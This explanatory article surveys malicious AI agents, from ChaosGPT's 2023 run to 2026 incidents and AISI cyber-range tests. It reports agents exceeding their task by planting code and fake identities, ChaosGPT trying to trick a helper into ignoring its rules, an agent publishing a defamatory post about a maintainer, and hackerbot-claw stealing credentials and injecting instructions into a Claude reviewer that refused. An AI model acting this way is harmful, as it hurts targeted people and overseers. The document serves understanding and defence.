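# Malicious autonomous AI agents, from ChaosGPT onward, and AI agents as a defence against them

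## AI agents, how they come to do harm, and what a defensive agent is

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and a memory, choosing and taking steps toward a goal. A language model on its own only produces text, but one connected to a web browser, a command line or an email account can book a journey, repair a program or break into a computer. A malicious agent is one whose operator has given it a harmful goal. In April 2023, an anonymous user told ChaosGPT, an early and much-publicised example, to destroy humanity, but it achieved nothing. By the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and defenders had begun using their own agents to look for flaws before attackers could find them.

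### The agent loop

A county librarian might ask an agent for a spreadsheet of the opening hours of twelve branch libraries. From this goal, the model makes a plan to find each branch's web page, read off the hours and fill in the table. It then writes a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format that requests the first page. The model cannot fetch the page itself, so the software around it, called the scaffold, fetches the page and passes the text back as the result. The scaffold also saves notes, such as the first branch's Friday closing time, which form the agent's memory. Then the scaffold runs the model again on the goal, the notes and the latest result, and the model picks the next step. If the fifth branch has taken its page down, the model may search for the branch by name or look for a council leaflet, though nobody wrote a rule for that case. The loop continues until the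 model reports that the table is complete, the scaffold reaches a limit on steps or spending, or the librarian stops it.

The model chooses the agent's actions, and the scaffold determines which actions are possible. Even a capable model cannot send email without an email tool. The operator supplies the goal, the passwords and the money. A weakness in any of these can make the whole agent fail. AutoGPT, a free scaffold that the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop to pursue an objective and up to five sub-goals set by the user. It often repeated one sub-task endlessly, which developers attributed to the lack of a lasting record of what it had already done.

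Automation is much older than this, and some of it also had memory and feedback. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a white paper for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, locate the difference in how much the designer fixes beforehand. The people who built trading bots and ad-buying platforms set their objectives and permitted actions in advance, so an observer could mostly list the ways they might fail. With an agent that picks its own tools and intermediate steps, nobody can write the full list. (The word "agent" here comes from computer science. In law an agent is someone with authority to act for another person and bind them, and an AI agent is not automatically that.)

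### Three routes to harm

The librarian's agent could end up doing damage by way of a harmful goal, a hijack or an out-of-scope action.

The simplest way for an agent to come to do harm is for its user to give it a harmful goal. If a thief asked the librarian's agent for staff passwords instead of opening hours, its planning, tool calls and memory would all work as before.

In a hijack, the operator's goal is innocent and an outsider takes over the agent. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker places text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, an attacker could hide a line on the seventh branch's page telling any visiting agent to email its user's address book to a stranger. The agent's loop creates this weakness because it passes both the librarian's request and the contents of the web page to the model as text,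 and the model cannot reliably tell which text is an instruction to follow.

An out-of-scope action is one the agent takes beyond what its operator authorised. Suppose the ninth branch keeps its hours behind a staff login, and the agent guesses the password to finish the table. The librarian did not ask the agent to break in, and no outsider interfered.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent can attempt an attack without hurting anyone. It ran seven models through them 122 times in all. CyberScoop reported that in 10 of those runs, two of the models took 19 malicious actions between them. They tried to insert harmful code into a real open-source software project, and they created fake online identities to press the project's maintainers into approving the code. The agents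 had been assigned to attack a mock network, and the open-source project was not part of the exercise. AISI pointed out that no model had escaped from its sealed test environment.

The same incident shows how one route to harm can lead to another. The agents left prompt injections where other automated AI systems might pick them up. If that had worked, one agent's out-of-scope action would have hijacked a second agent, whose operator had never heard of the test. In some runs, one model left public notes for another on the code-sharing site GitHub. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argues that groups of agents can produce coordinated attacks and secret collusion that nobody could predict by examining each agent alone. The GitHub notes are a modest example, but they occurred without anyone setting out to build a team of attackers.

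Who is to blame depends on how the harm came about. An operator who sets a harmful goal is to blame, though people can still argue about whether the model's developer should have refused to serve him. The operator of a hijacked agent is a victim, but may have been careless. When an agent acts outside its scope, nobody may have wanted the result. Tang and Saadé conclude that the law on principals and agents, product liability and contracts gives only partial guidance here, because responsibility no longer depends on a single click or moment of authorisation. They recommend keeping records of where an agent came from, what its operator authorised and in what setting it ran, and using permissions that someone can withdraw as the agent's behaviour changes. These measures would help a great deal when the operator meant no harm, but less when the operator is malicious and has every reason to keep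 no records.

The remedies also differ. A developer can train its model to refuse a request for stolen passwords, but the model has no reason to refuse a harmless request, such as one for opening hours. An operator can limit both hijacks and out-of-scope actions by withholding any tool or password the task does not need, but a malicious operator won't do this. The owner of the machine under attack controls neither the model's training nor the agent's access to tools and passwords. All three routes can produce the same run of login attempts in the server's logs, and the owner has to block them before learning who or what is behind them.

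### Who chooses, and who can stop it

The term "autonomous" is too broad to be useful unless it is also clear who chooses the target, who chooses the steps, and who can stop the run. These three things vary independently.

| | Chooses the target | Chooses the steps | Can stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled script | Its author | Its author | Its operator |
| Agent attacking a test range | The testers | The model | The testers |
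| Agent with an open-ended goal, such as ChaosGPT | The model | The model | The operator, or the company that serves the model |
| Traditional worm | The program, by a fixed rule | Its author | Nobody, once it has spread |

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. A traditional worm has no intelligence and follows steps that its author wrote beforehand, yet it is the hardest entry in the table to stop. An agent that plans very well but depends on an account its provider can close is easier to defend against.

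If the model runs on its developer's servers, every turn of the loop passes through them and the developer can cut it off. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produced. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that users can strip out the safeguards, share copies and work on private machines. AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Open weights also let a hospital or a small firm keep its data in-house, cut its costs and rely on a model that no provider can alter or withdraw. AISI says governments and developers have to balance these benefits against the risk. When an open-weight model runs on a user's own machine, its developer cannot stop the run and so does not belong in the last column of the table.

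### Four activities under the name of AI defence

A defensive agent is an AI agent that its operator uses to find and repair weaknesses, detect attacks or stop an attacking agent. People use "AI defence" for all of these jobs and also for striking back at an attacker, although the work and the permission needed are quite different.

A defensive agent can find and fix vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker misuse software, before anyone attacks. The change that removes a vulnerability is called a patch. Over two weeks, AISI staff used a range of advanced models to search for faulty settings in a staging copy of AISI's own research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. Schroeder de Witt describes more elaborate systems in which a planning agent divides up the job, specialised agents work on the flaw and its patch, and another agent feeds test inputs to the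 software to check that the repair is correct and safe. Much of the work before the repair is the same as an attacker's. An agent is defensive because of what its operator uses it for, and the underlying model may be identical to an attacker's.

Detection means noticing that an attack is under way, from signs such as odd logins, unusual traffic or a program behaving abnormally. Large organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches for these signs but often gets more alerts than it can read. Researchers have tried to automate the sorting of alerts. In one line of work that Schroeder de Witt surveys, a program learns which alerts to examine first while playing against a simulated attacker that tries to exploit its priorities.

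Containment stops an attack inside the defender's own network. A person or an agent disconnects the infected machine, cancels the stolen password and restores the files from backup. An agent can do this faster than a person, but if it disconnects a healthy server by mistake, it causes the same kind of disruption as an attack.

A defender can also act against the attacker on machines outside its control, which is a form of active defence. It might disable the server that directs the attack, or alter a stranger's infected computer. Repair, detection and containment can all take place on machines that the defender owns or has permission to manage, but to act on other machines the defender must first identify the owner and then find authority to act. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that, after the newest UK tests, the National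 Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations only on measures for their own systems, which were to find and address vulnerabilities within hours, monitor continuously, and be able to isolate and recover compromised systems.

### What agents could do by late 2026

The newest official measurement is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weak path for the model to discover.

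Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the network and the NCSC helped to review its design. The corporate, management and research sides of the fictional company had separate account systems, internal traffic was encrypted or signed, and the machines had automated protection. Each agent began on a computer connected to the network, without a login, and was told only to gain administrative control of the research side. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 of its finished runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its own. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to AISI, the successful agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen agents do on earlier ranges.

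The cost was low. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that developers count when charging for a model's use. At GPT-4's lowest input price in spring 2023, three cents per thousand tokens, that many would have cost about $2,200.

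Several conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what the public could get from them. It had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, which did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onward. More seriously, a mistake in the network's router let the agents reach internal systems without breaking into the outward-facing ones. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's researchers calling this "a position of assumed compromise". The result is therefore good evidence of what an agent can do once inside a network, but weak evidence about whether it can get in.

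Zero Energy also had no security operations centre and no human or AI responders. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, suggests that the absence of defenders matters. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on evasion it scored 52%, compared with Sol's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems at odds with AISI's description of Zero Energy as hardened. The router mistake and the missing defenders probably explain some of the difference, and the two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened".

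AISI expects that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human steering the agent could all improve on this result. Most real organisations do not resemble Zero Energy, and many are less secure. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. Models are also improving quickly. In April 2026 AISI said that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. That same month Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

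It is harder to say how long such ability will stay behind a developer's safeguards. In its first public comparison, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had achieved in February on a set of 70 narrow tasks. Haigh expects open-weight models comparable to Astra during 2027, assuming the lag stays at four to six months. AISI warned, however, that its comparison does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jumps that closed models have made since Mythos Preview.

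## ChaosGPT, the agent told to destroy humanity

ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, and its anonymous operator posted a video of its run on 5 April 2023. The agent ran web searches, failed to recruit a helper and posted a few tweets. It did no known damage. The operator published enough of the run for outsiders to follow the agent's steps and argue about what they meant.

### How Auto-GPT worked

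Toran Bruce Richards uploaded Auto-GPT to GitHub on 30 March 2023, according to Fortune (2023). He intended it for business, and its early instructions describe a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". Users supplied a name, a role and their goals, and the program wrote every later prompt itself.

At each turn the model filled in several text fields. Under "thoughts" it wrote what to do next, under "reasoning" why, under "plan" a short list of steps, and under "criticism" a comment on its own approach. The model wrote these because the prompt asked for them, and they may not match the process that produced its choice.

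The agent could search the web, read pages, save and open files, run code and start helper agents. A helper was another session with a language model, which the main agent could give a task and which replied in text. In the standard set-up, GPT-4 did the main work, and OpenAI's older and cheaper GPT-3.5 summarised files.

By default, Auto-GPT paused after proposing each action until the user typed an approval. "Continuous" mode removed that pause, though the user could still end the program from the keyboard. The instructions advised against using this mode and warned that the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise". They also told users to set spending limits, since a day of work on the project could cost $20 in OpenAI fees.

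### The published run

The video lasts about 25 minutes. It opens with the agent in continuous mode, as Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture, records. The operator had assigned the agent a character, which The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* quotes as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". It had five goals:

- destroy humanity
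- establish global dominance
- cause chaos and destruction
- control humanity through manipulation
- attain immortality

Each goal came with a motive. According to the list a user copied into *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the AI causes chaos "for its own amusement or experimentation".

Futurism reproduced the agent's first turn. Under "thoughts", the agent proposed finding the most destructive weapons available to humans, and under "reasoning" it wrote that this would help it plan for chaos, dominance and eventually immortality. Its three-step plan was to search Google for "most destructive weapons", to analyse the results and write an article about them, and to design strategies for including the weapons in its long-term planning. Under "criticism", it wrote that it would need other GPT agents to help.

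The search turned up a news article about the Tsar Bomba, the nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), the agent then chose to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in destructive weapons.

ChaosGPT also started a helper agent running on GPT-3.5 and asked it to research deadly weapons. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then planned to deceive the helper and instruct it to ignore its programming. The helper still refused, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself. Vice places this episode after the decision to tweet, while Futurism describes it before mentioning any tweets, so the order is uncertain.

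The agent turned to Twitter after reviewing its goals and rejecting most of them for now, according to a passage that Futurism quotes. Destroying humanity might take power and resources it did not have, global dominance was "inefficient", and causing chaos would be easy but would bring it no closer to its final aim. Manipulation was possible with what it already had. The Decoder adds that the agent planned to manipulate people only within the law, which is odd given its goals. This limit may be a trace of the model's safety training, or just the kind of phrase that turns up in business plans.

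The account posted two tweets on 5 April. One called the Tsar Bomba the most powerful nuclear device ever created and asked what would happen if the agent got its hands on one. The other called human beings destructive and selfish and said that "we must eliminate them". When Vice looked, the account had 19 followers and followed only OpenAI's account. Within a week the two tweets had more than 160 and 400 likes, and the video had more than 119,000 views. Most of the audience therefore came to watch a person's video about the agent, and few came through the agent's own attempt to win followers. On 9 April the account began trying to recruit internet personalities, with no reported success.

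### The model and the operator

Reports differ on which model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder says it used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, a paid service that lets other software call the company's models. A poster on the *ChaosGPT* thread says it mostly used GPT-4. According to Know Your Meme's summary, the video's description mentions a modified Auto-GPT and the OpenAI API without naming a model.

ChaosGPT's main agent probably ran on GPT-4, which was Auto-GPT's default. Another Auto-GPT user, whose agent appears below, had GPT-4 directing GPT-3.5 helpers that same month. Vice described a GPT-3.5 helper joining an agent built on the best public models, which fits the same arrangement. However, Auto-GPT also had a setting that ran everything on GPT-3.5, for people who did not yet have access to GPT-4, and the published evidence does not rule out that the operator used it.

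Either way the model ran on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could have ended the run. None of the reports says whether it did.

The operator gave no name and no reason for running ChaosGPT. It is also unclear how long the agent ran. The tweets of 9 April came four days after the video, but the agent may not have run all that time, and the operator may have written the tweets. A poster on OpenAI's forum asked, "Who's to say ChaosGPT is even running?" and pointed out that anyone could run such an agent on a laptop and that it would stop when the laptop was off.

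### Why it achieved nothing

The agent's main weakness shows in its first plan. The first two steps were a web search and an article, and the third, to design strategies for using the weapons, postponed the planning. The plan did not cover how the agent would obtain a nuclear bomb or what it would need to obtain first. *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a US research non-profit, observed that such agents struggled with long-term planning and repeated their own mistakes.

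Better planning would not have helped much, because ChaosGPT had no access to anything that mattered. Its operator had given it a browser, a folder, some helper agents and the ability to run code, but it had no stolen passwords and no way into a laboratory or a military network. Code execution was the most dangerous of these tools, since an agent can in principle use it to attack other computers, but no published account describes ChaosGPT doing so. The forum's more technical posters thought it would have gained little by trying. One of them, who compared ChaosGPT to a troll bot, wrote that most critical systems sit behind passwords and that the agent had no advantage over an ordinary hacker in getting past them.

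Auto-GPT also had little memory, as Possum Hodgkin (2023) explains in *How I built an AI to save the world*. The model learned nothing from the run. The scaffold copied a couple of earlier responses and the latest search results into each new prompt, and the model continued from there. A database or file could hold more, but its contents affected the next step only if the scaffold put them back into the prompt. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, likewise blamed Auto-GPT's tendency to "go off the rails" on the limited amount of text the model could take in at once. This limit helps to explain the endless repetition of sub-tasks, which also cost money because every turn was a paid call to OpenAI.

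Hodgkin, who works in the Australian public sector, had seen this happen. In April 2023 he ran an Auto-GPT agent called Gaia for four days and gave it a large library of books and the goal of making a good future. On the first day it started helpers to read the books, but their notes were poor. On the second day it reported that it had written a mission statement, but the file contained only an outline of what one should say. By the third day it was planning an education programme for every group in the world, including animals and plants.

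On the fourth day Gaia proposed to write itself a new file system, which Hodgkin could see it did not need. After that, the agent could not tell whether it had any helpers. It reported having 64 gigabytes of memory and four processor cores, and both figures were wrong. It then began to answer like an ordinary chatbot with no role, and eventually returned only the blank form it should have filled in. This is one man's account of one heavily customised agent, but it follows a run for longer than the ChaosGPT video does. The goal was also harmless, so the breakdown cannot have come from a model resisting an evil instruction.

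Shorter trials that spring found similar trouble with everyday jobs. Will Knight of Wired asked Auto-GPT to find a public figure's email address, and it did not find the right one. Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware thought it "might be too autonomous to be useful", because it neither asked what he meant nor let him correct it along the way. A reviewer who had it compare laptops got a fuller report with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. Some users found it quick at gathering market research, which is mostly searching and summarising, the two things ChaosGPT also managed.

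All of this describes the agents of 2023. The agents in AISI's Zero Energy test of 2026 typically worked toward a single goal for 15 hours or more and reached it, so loops and lost notes are no longer a reliable safeguard against malicious agents.

### A joke, a warning, or proof of what people will do

Many viewers took ChaosGPT as a joke. Posters on OpenAI's forum called it clickbait and compared it to Professor Chaos, the would-be supervillain of the cartoon *South Park*. One suggested that it made all the classic villain's mistakes because models learn from text that contains many film and cartoon villains but few real people trying to take over the world. Another thought it was obviously a comedy because the agent published its secret reasoning. A user of the Auto-GPT chat server wrote "This is not funny", but Vice's reporter disagreed.

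This reading has much to support it. The operator wrote the part of a cartoon villain motivated by amusement, and the model played it. A similar story circulated about an agent with the goal of making paperclips, although the person who told it could not remember where he had seen it. Philosophers use a paperclip-making AI as a standard example of how a harmless goal could lead to catastrophe, and this agent supposedly recognised the danger and began researching AI safety instead. If the story is true, both agents were following plots that people had already written.

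Even if the run was a performance, the operator did connect a model to the internet, allow it to run code and switch off the approval step. Auto-GPT would have taken the same actions for an operator who was serious, and the run was safe only because the agent was so weak.

The Center for AI Safety treated the run as a warning. It judged that ChaosGPT lacked the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons, and that a tweet was about the worst it could do, but it worried about later systems and about tools like Auto-GPT that reduce human oversight of AI. Futurism found the human motives behind the experiment more worrying than anything the agent had done. At least one member of OpenAI's forum wrote that ChaosGPT had persuaded him to support the much-discussed proposal for a six-month pause in AI development, which he had not supported before. He feared that the agent might hack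 into something like a country's nuclear weapons. When another member replied that OpenAI had already tested GPT-4 and found it less effective at hacking than a human professional, he asked what would happen when a later model, such as GPT-5, got better at it.

Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, repeated the warning later in 2023 in a survey of catastrophic AI risks written with two co-authors. They wrote that the project had bypassed the model's safety filters. The reports of the run don't fully support this. The only recorded attempt to persuade a model to break its rules was ChaosGPT's appeal to its helper, which refused. Nobody describes any trick used on the main agent beyond assigning it a character and five goals through OpenAI's ordinary paid service. Hodgkin thought an Auto-GPT agent remained bound by all of OpenAI's rules and safety measures.

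Hodgkin's account is a little too comforting. The safeguards did not stop the main model from accepting the role of an AI bent on killing everyone, or from writing a tweet that called for the elimination of human beings. One likely reason is that the scaffold split the goal into small requests. A schoolchild might look up a famous bomb for homework, so a safeguard that judges one step at a time has little reason to block the search. The agent never attempted anything dangerous, so the run cannot show whether the safeguards would have blocked a request for real help with a weapon.

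ChaosGPT can also be read a third way, as proof that if an agent can be given a terrible goal, somebody will give it one. The Center for AI Safety connects this with the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when many people can each take an action alone, it happens if even one of them decides to do it, whatever the rest think. If someone builds an AI that can cause severe harm, a single person could tell it to.

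If 100,000 people can run a capable agent, and each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving it a murderous goal, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63%. With a million people, it is above 99.99%. These figures are invented, but they show why the good sense of the average user offers little protection once many people have access. Auto-GPT was also easy to set up. Hodgkin had to copy the code, install some supporting software, and sign up for several online services with a credit card.

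ChaosGPT supports part of this argument. Within six days of Auto-GPT's release, somebody had given an agent the goal of destroying humanity, which makes it hard to hope that nobody would. It is weaker evidence about people who would want such an agent to succeed, because a prankster might lose interest if the agent could really work, and a sincere attacker would be unlikely to post a video of it. Individuals have nonetheless continued to release their own agents, including some in 2026.

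A single willing operator can start an agent, but he still needs a model capable of the harm and a company or computer to run it. At the time, some people who worried about AI risk were slightly reassured that OpenAI could cut off any agent built on its API, but they did not think an agent running on an open-weight model could be stopped the same way.

Another objection, from the opposite direction, was that the evil goal was a distraction. It held that ChaosGPT was exactly as dangerous as an Auto-GPT agent told to bake cookies, because the danger depends on how capable the system is and whether anyone can control it. This is right about capability, and the out-of-scope actions in AISI's tests show that an agent can attack strangers without a murderous goal. But the goal affects who will help stop the agent. The owner of a cookie-baking agent will want to shut it down if it starts breaking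 into computers, while an operator who asked for destruction may not.

### The agents meant to oppose it

Some of ChaosGPT's followers talked of setting another agent against it. Posters on OpenAI's forum called this agent "StoicAI" and looked forward to seeing the two talk to each other. Another member objected that ChaosGPT was mostly GPT-4 with its own output fed back to it, so anyone who wanted to argue with it could open ChatGPT and get much the same thing. The thread does not show that anyone built StoicAI. One member said his own version of BabyAGI, another agent program of that spring, did "good stuff, not bad", but he did not claim that it opposed anyone.

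Hodgkin wrote that he built Gaia to do "the exact opposite of ChaosGPT". He is a Quaker, and he took Gaia's values from a Quaker list that includes peace, integrity and equality. Gaia's goal was the opposite of ChaosGPT's, but it did not look for ChaosGPT, warn anyone about it or protect any computers, so it was not a defensive agent in the sense used here. After the breakdown, Hodgkin restarted Gaia with some changes and remained hopeful.

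A better opponent probably could not have done much against ChaosGPT, which had not broken into anything and so left no intrusion to detect or damage to repair. It ran on its operator's machine, and a rival agent could have reached it there only by breaking in. Later arguments for defensive AI concern agents that do attack other people's systems. In April 2023, three parties could interfere with ChaosGPT without hacking anyone: its operator, who could close the program; OpenAI, which could close his account; and Twitter, which carried its messages. Only Twitter is reported to have acted. A member of OpenAI's forum noted that Twitter had banned ChaosGPT's account, and thought the ban a little unfair because the project was obviously a joke.

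## Agents that private individuals released on the open internet in 2026

By early 2026, a hobbyist could start an agent, leave it unattended for days and expect it to do useful work. Many used OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 under a different name. OpenClaw is a scaffold that runs on the user's machine, receives instructions through messaging apps and can use either a proprietary or an open-weight model.

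*When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation among agents, describes a few text files on which an OpenClaw agent's behaviour depends heavily. SOUL.md gives the agent its character and beliefs, HEARTBEAT.md its routine, and MEMORY.md what it should remember between sessions. At each "heartbeat" the scaffold wakes the agent, which checks its accounts, decides whether to act and goes dormant again. Auto-GPT's continuous mode had also let agents run without approval in 2023, but they soon lost track of what they had done. OpenClaw agents could read their files when they woke, and the models of 2026 could use them much better than those of 2023 could have.

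### The manifestos on Moltbook

On 28 January 2026, Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where only agents were allowed to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University, reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. The agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and published manifestos against humanity.

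The most contentious of these, "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", came from an agent named Evil. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* (2026) quotes its promise that "the age of humans is a nightmare that we will end now". The post received tens of thousands of upvotes but little discussion, and another agent mocked it as edgy. The upvotes are weak evidence of what agents in general preferred. The security firm Wiz found that Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each, so a few people could have cast most of the votes.

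Evil's instructions do not appear to be public. Its operator may have asked for a manifesto or given the agent a villain's character. The operator may also have written the post personally, because Moltbook had left its database unsecured and anyone who found the opening could post as any agent. The Daily Dot reported on a user who shared screenshots of himself telling his bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". Even a neutral request might have produced something similar. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that models were trained on both Reddit posts and science fiction about AI, so an agent told to post on Moltbook will write a Reddit-style comment full of AI clichés.

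Li tried to measure the human share from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by a person should post at irregular intervals. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a score of about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3, although both average four hours. Li classed accounts that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

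Li also traced six of the site's viral phenomena to their origins, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, had separately found that several viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

The timing test is imperfect because, as Li acknowledges, agents can also post irregularly when they have technical faults or when their characters make them selective. Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional wording and the profile of the account's owner, had no statistical relation to timing. The best support for the test comes from the period after Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours over the database flaw, when owners had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after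 it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, which is consistent with these being the accounts that had a person close at hand.

An agent that posts at regular intervals may still have got its ideas from a person. *When Agents Talk* points out that a person can write harmful behaviour into the configuration files and let the agent carry it out. People therefore probably started most of the talk of extinction, but Li's percentages describe accounts, so they cannot show who wrote a particular post.

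There is no sign that the manifestos led to an attack, and nobody had to stop one. Moltbook's open database did expose login keys, email addresses and private messages. Researchers at the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway found prompt injections in 2.6% of the content they examined. Until the platform intervened, four accounts that posted within a fraction of a second of one another wrote 32% of all comments. Moltbook stayed open, and Meta bought it in March.

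### MJ Rathbun's attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a hit piece on Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a chart-drawing library with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh recounts the incident in a series of blog posts, including *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent had submitted a small change to make the code faster. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a human who understands each contribution, and because he had set this task aside for beginners.

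The agent searched through his past work and looked up personal information about him. It then published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", which accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. Willison (2026) noted that the agent answered the rejection with a link to the post. The agent later posted an apology saying that it had "crossed a line", as quoted in heise online's *WTF*, but left the original post online.

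Several days later the operator came forward anonymously. Their statement, which Shambaugh published, described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's job was to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and keep a blog about its work. When it reported that someone had commented, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted.

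The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to stand down when it was right and to champion free speech. Under "The Only Real Rule", the file told the agent not to be an asshole. It contained no instructions to attack people and none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The agent may have written some of the combative lines itself, because OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md says the agent can revise it. The operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" had appeared.

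Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is the agent's GitHub activity record, which shows it working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. Shambaugh found that the attack appeared eight hours in. The operator's statement also had spelling mistakes and a wandering style that the agent's posts lacked. This evidence makes it unlikely that a person typed everything, but the operator could have ordered the attack in one short message without disturbing the pattern. The main evidence that the operator didn't do so is the operator's own word, which outsiders cannot check.

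The attack did Shambaugh some harm, but not much. About a quarter of the online comments he saw supported the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. Ars Technica then had to withdraw an article about the incident because it included quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him. He spent hours on a public reply the same day, but he called the attack "ineffectual" and thought it would work better against someone with more to hide.

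The agent kept submitting code to other projects for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the account then became inactive. He had also asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record.

### hackerbot-claw

Later that month, an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking software projects on GitHub. Its profile described an "autonomous security research agent" powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. The most detailed report on the attacks is *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026). Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells protection against this kind of attack.

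Many projects run automatic jobs whenever an outsider proposes a change, for example to test the code. If a project sets up such a job carelessly, the outsider's code runs with the project's own access rights. According to its profile, the agent used an index of 47 vulnerability patterns to scan public projects for weaknesses of this kind, confirm them and try them out. The operator's exact instructions are unclear, but trying out a weakness on a stranger's project without permission is an attack.

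The agent targeted at least seven projects, including projects belonging to Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. Orca Security dates four of the attacks to 28 February. At awesome-go, a popular list of software resources, the agent made six attempts over 18 hours. The first four failed, but it changed its approach each time and eventually stole a credential that let it alter the project.

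Sharma's totals for the successful attacks range from four to six. His evidence is firm for three projects, including awesome-go. At Microsoft and Datadog, jobs that should have taken moments stalled for more than two minutes, so the attacker's code probably ran. At another project, the attack started but failed because of an encoding error.

The worst damage was to Trivy, a security scanner that thousands of organisations use. The attacker stole a powerful credential, and 19 minutes after the compromised job ran, someone used it to deface the project's front page with a joking message to its owners, "You're safe now, king". Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, reported that the credential was also used to make the project private, delete years of released versions and upload a suspicious file to a marketplace for programmers' tools.

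In its *hackerbot-claw Operation Review*, Upwind guesses that the operator was a security tester. The jokey message fits that guess, but the deleted releases are hard to reconcile with it. Upwind also calls the attacker fully autonomous, but the public evidence for this is weaker than in MJ Rathbun's case. The number and speed of the attacks suggest automation, but the claim that a model chose them comes from the hackerbot-claw account itself.

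Another target, the ambient-code project, used Anthropic's Claude Code to review proposed changes. Claude Code treats a file of project instructions as trusted, and hackerbot-claw submitted a change that replaced this file with instructions to deface a page, save the unauthorised change and post a false approval. The reviewer, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the prompt injection, refused to follow it and warned the maintainers. The attacker then disguised the instructions as ordinary review guidelines. Claude refused again, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

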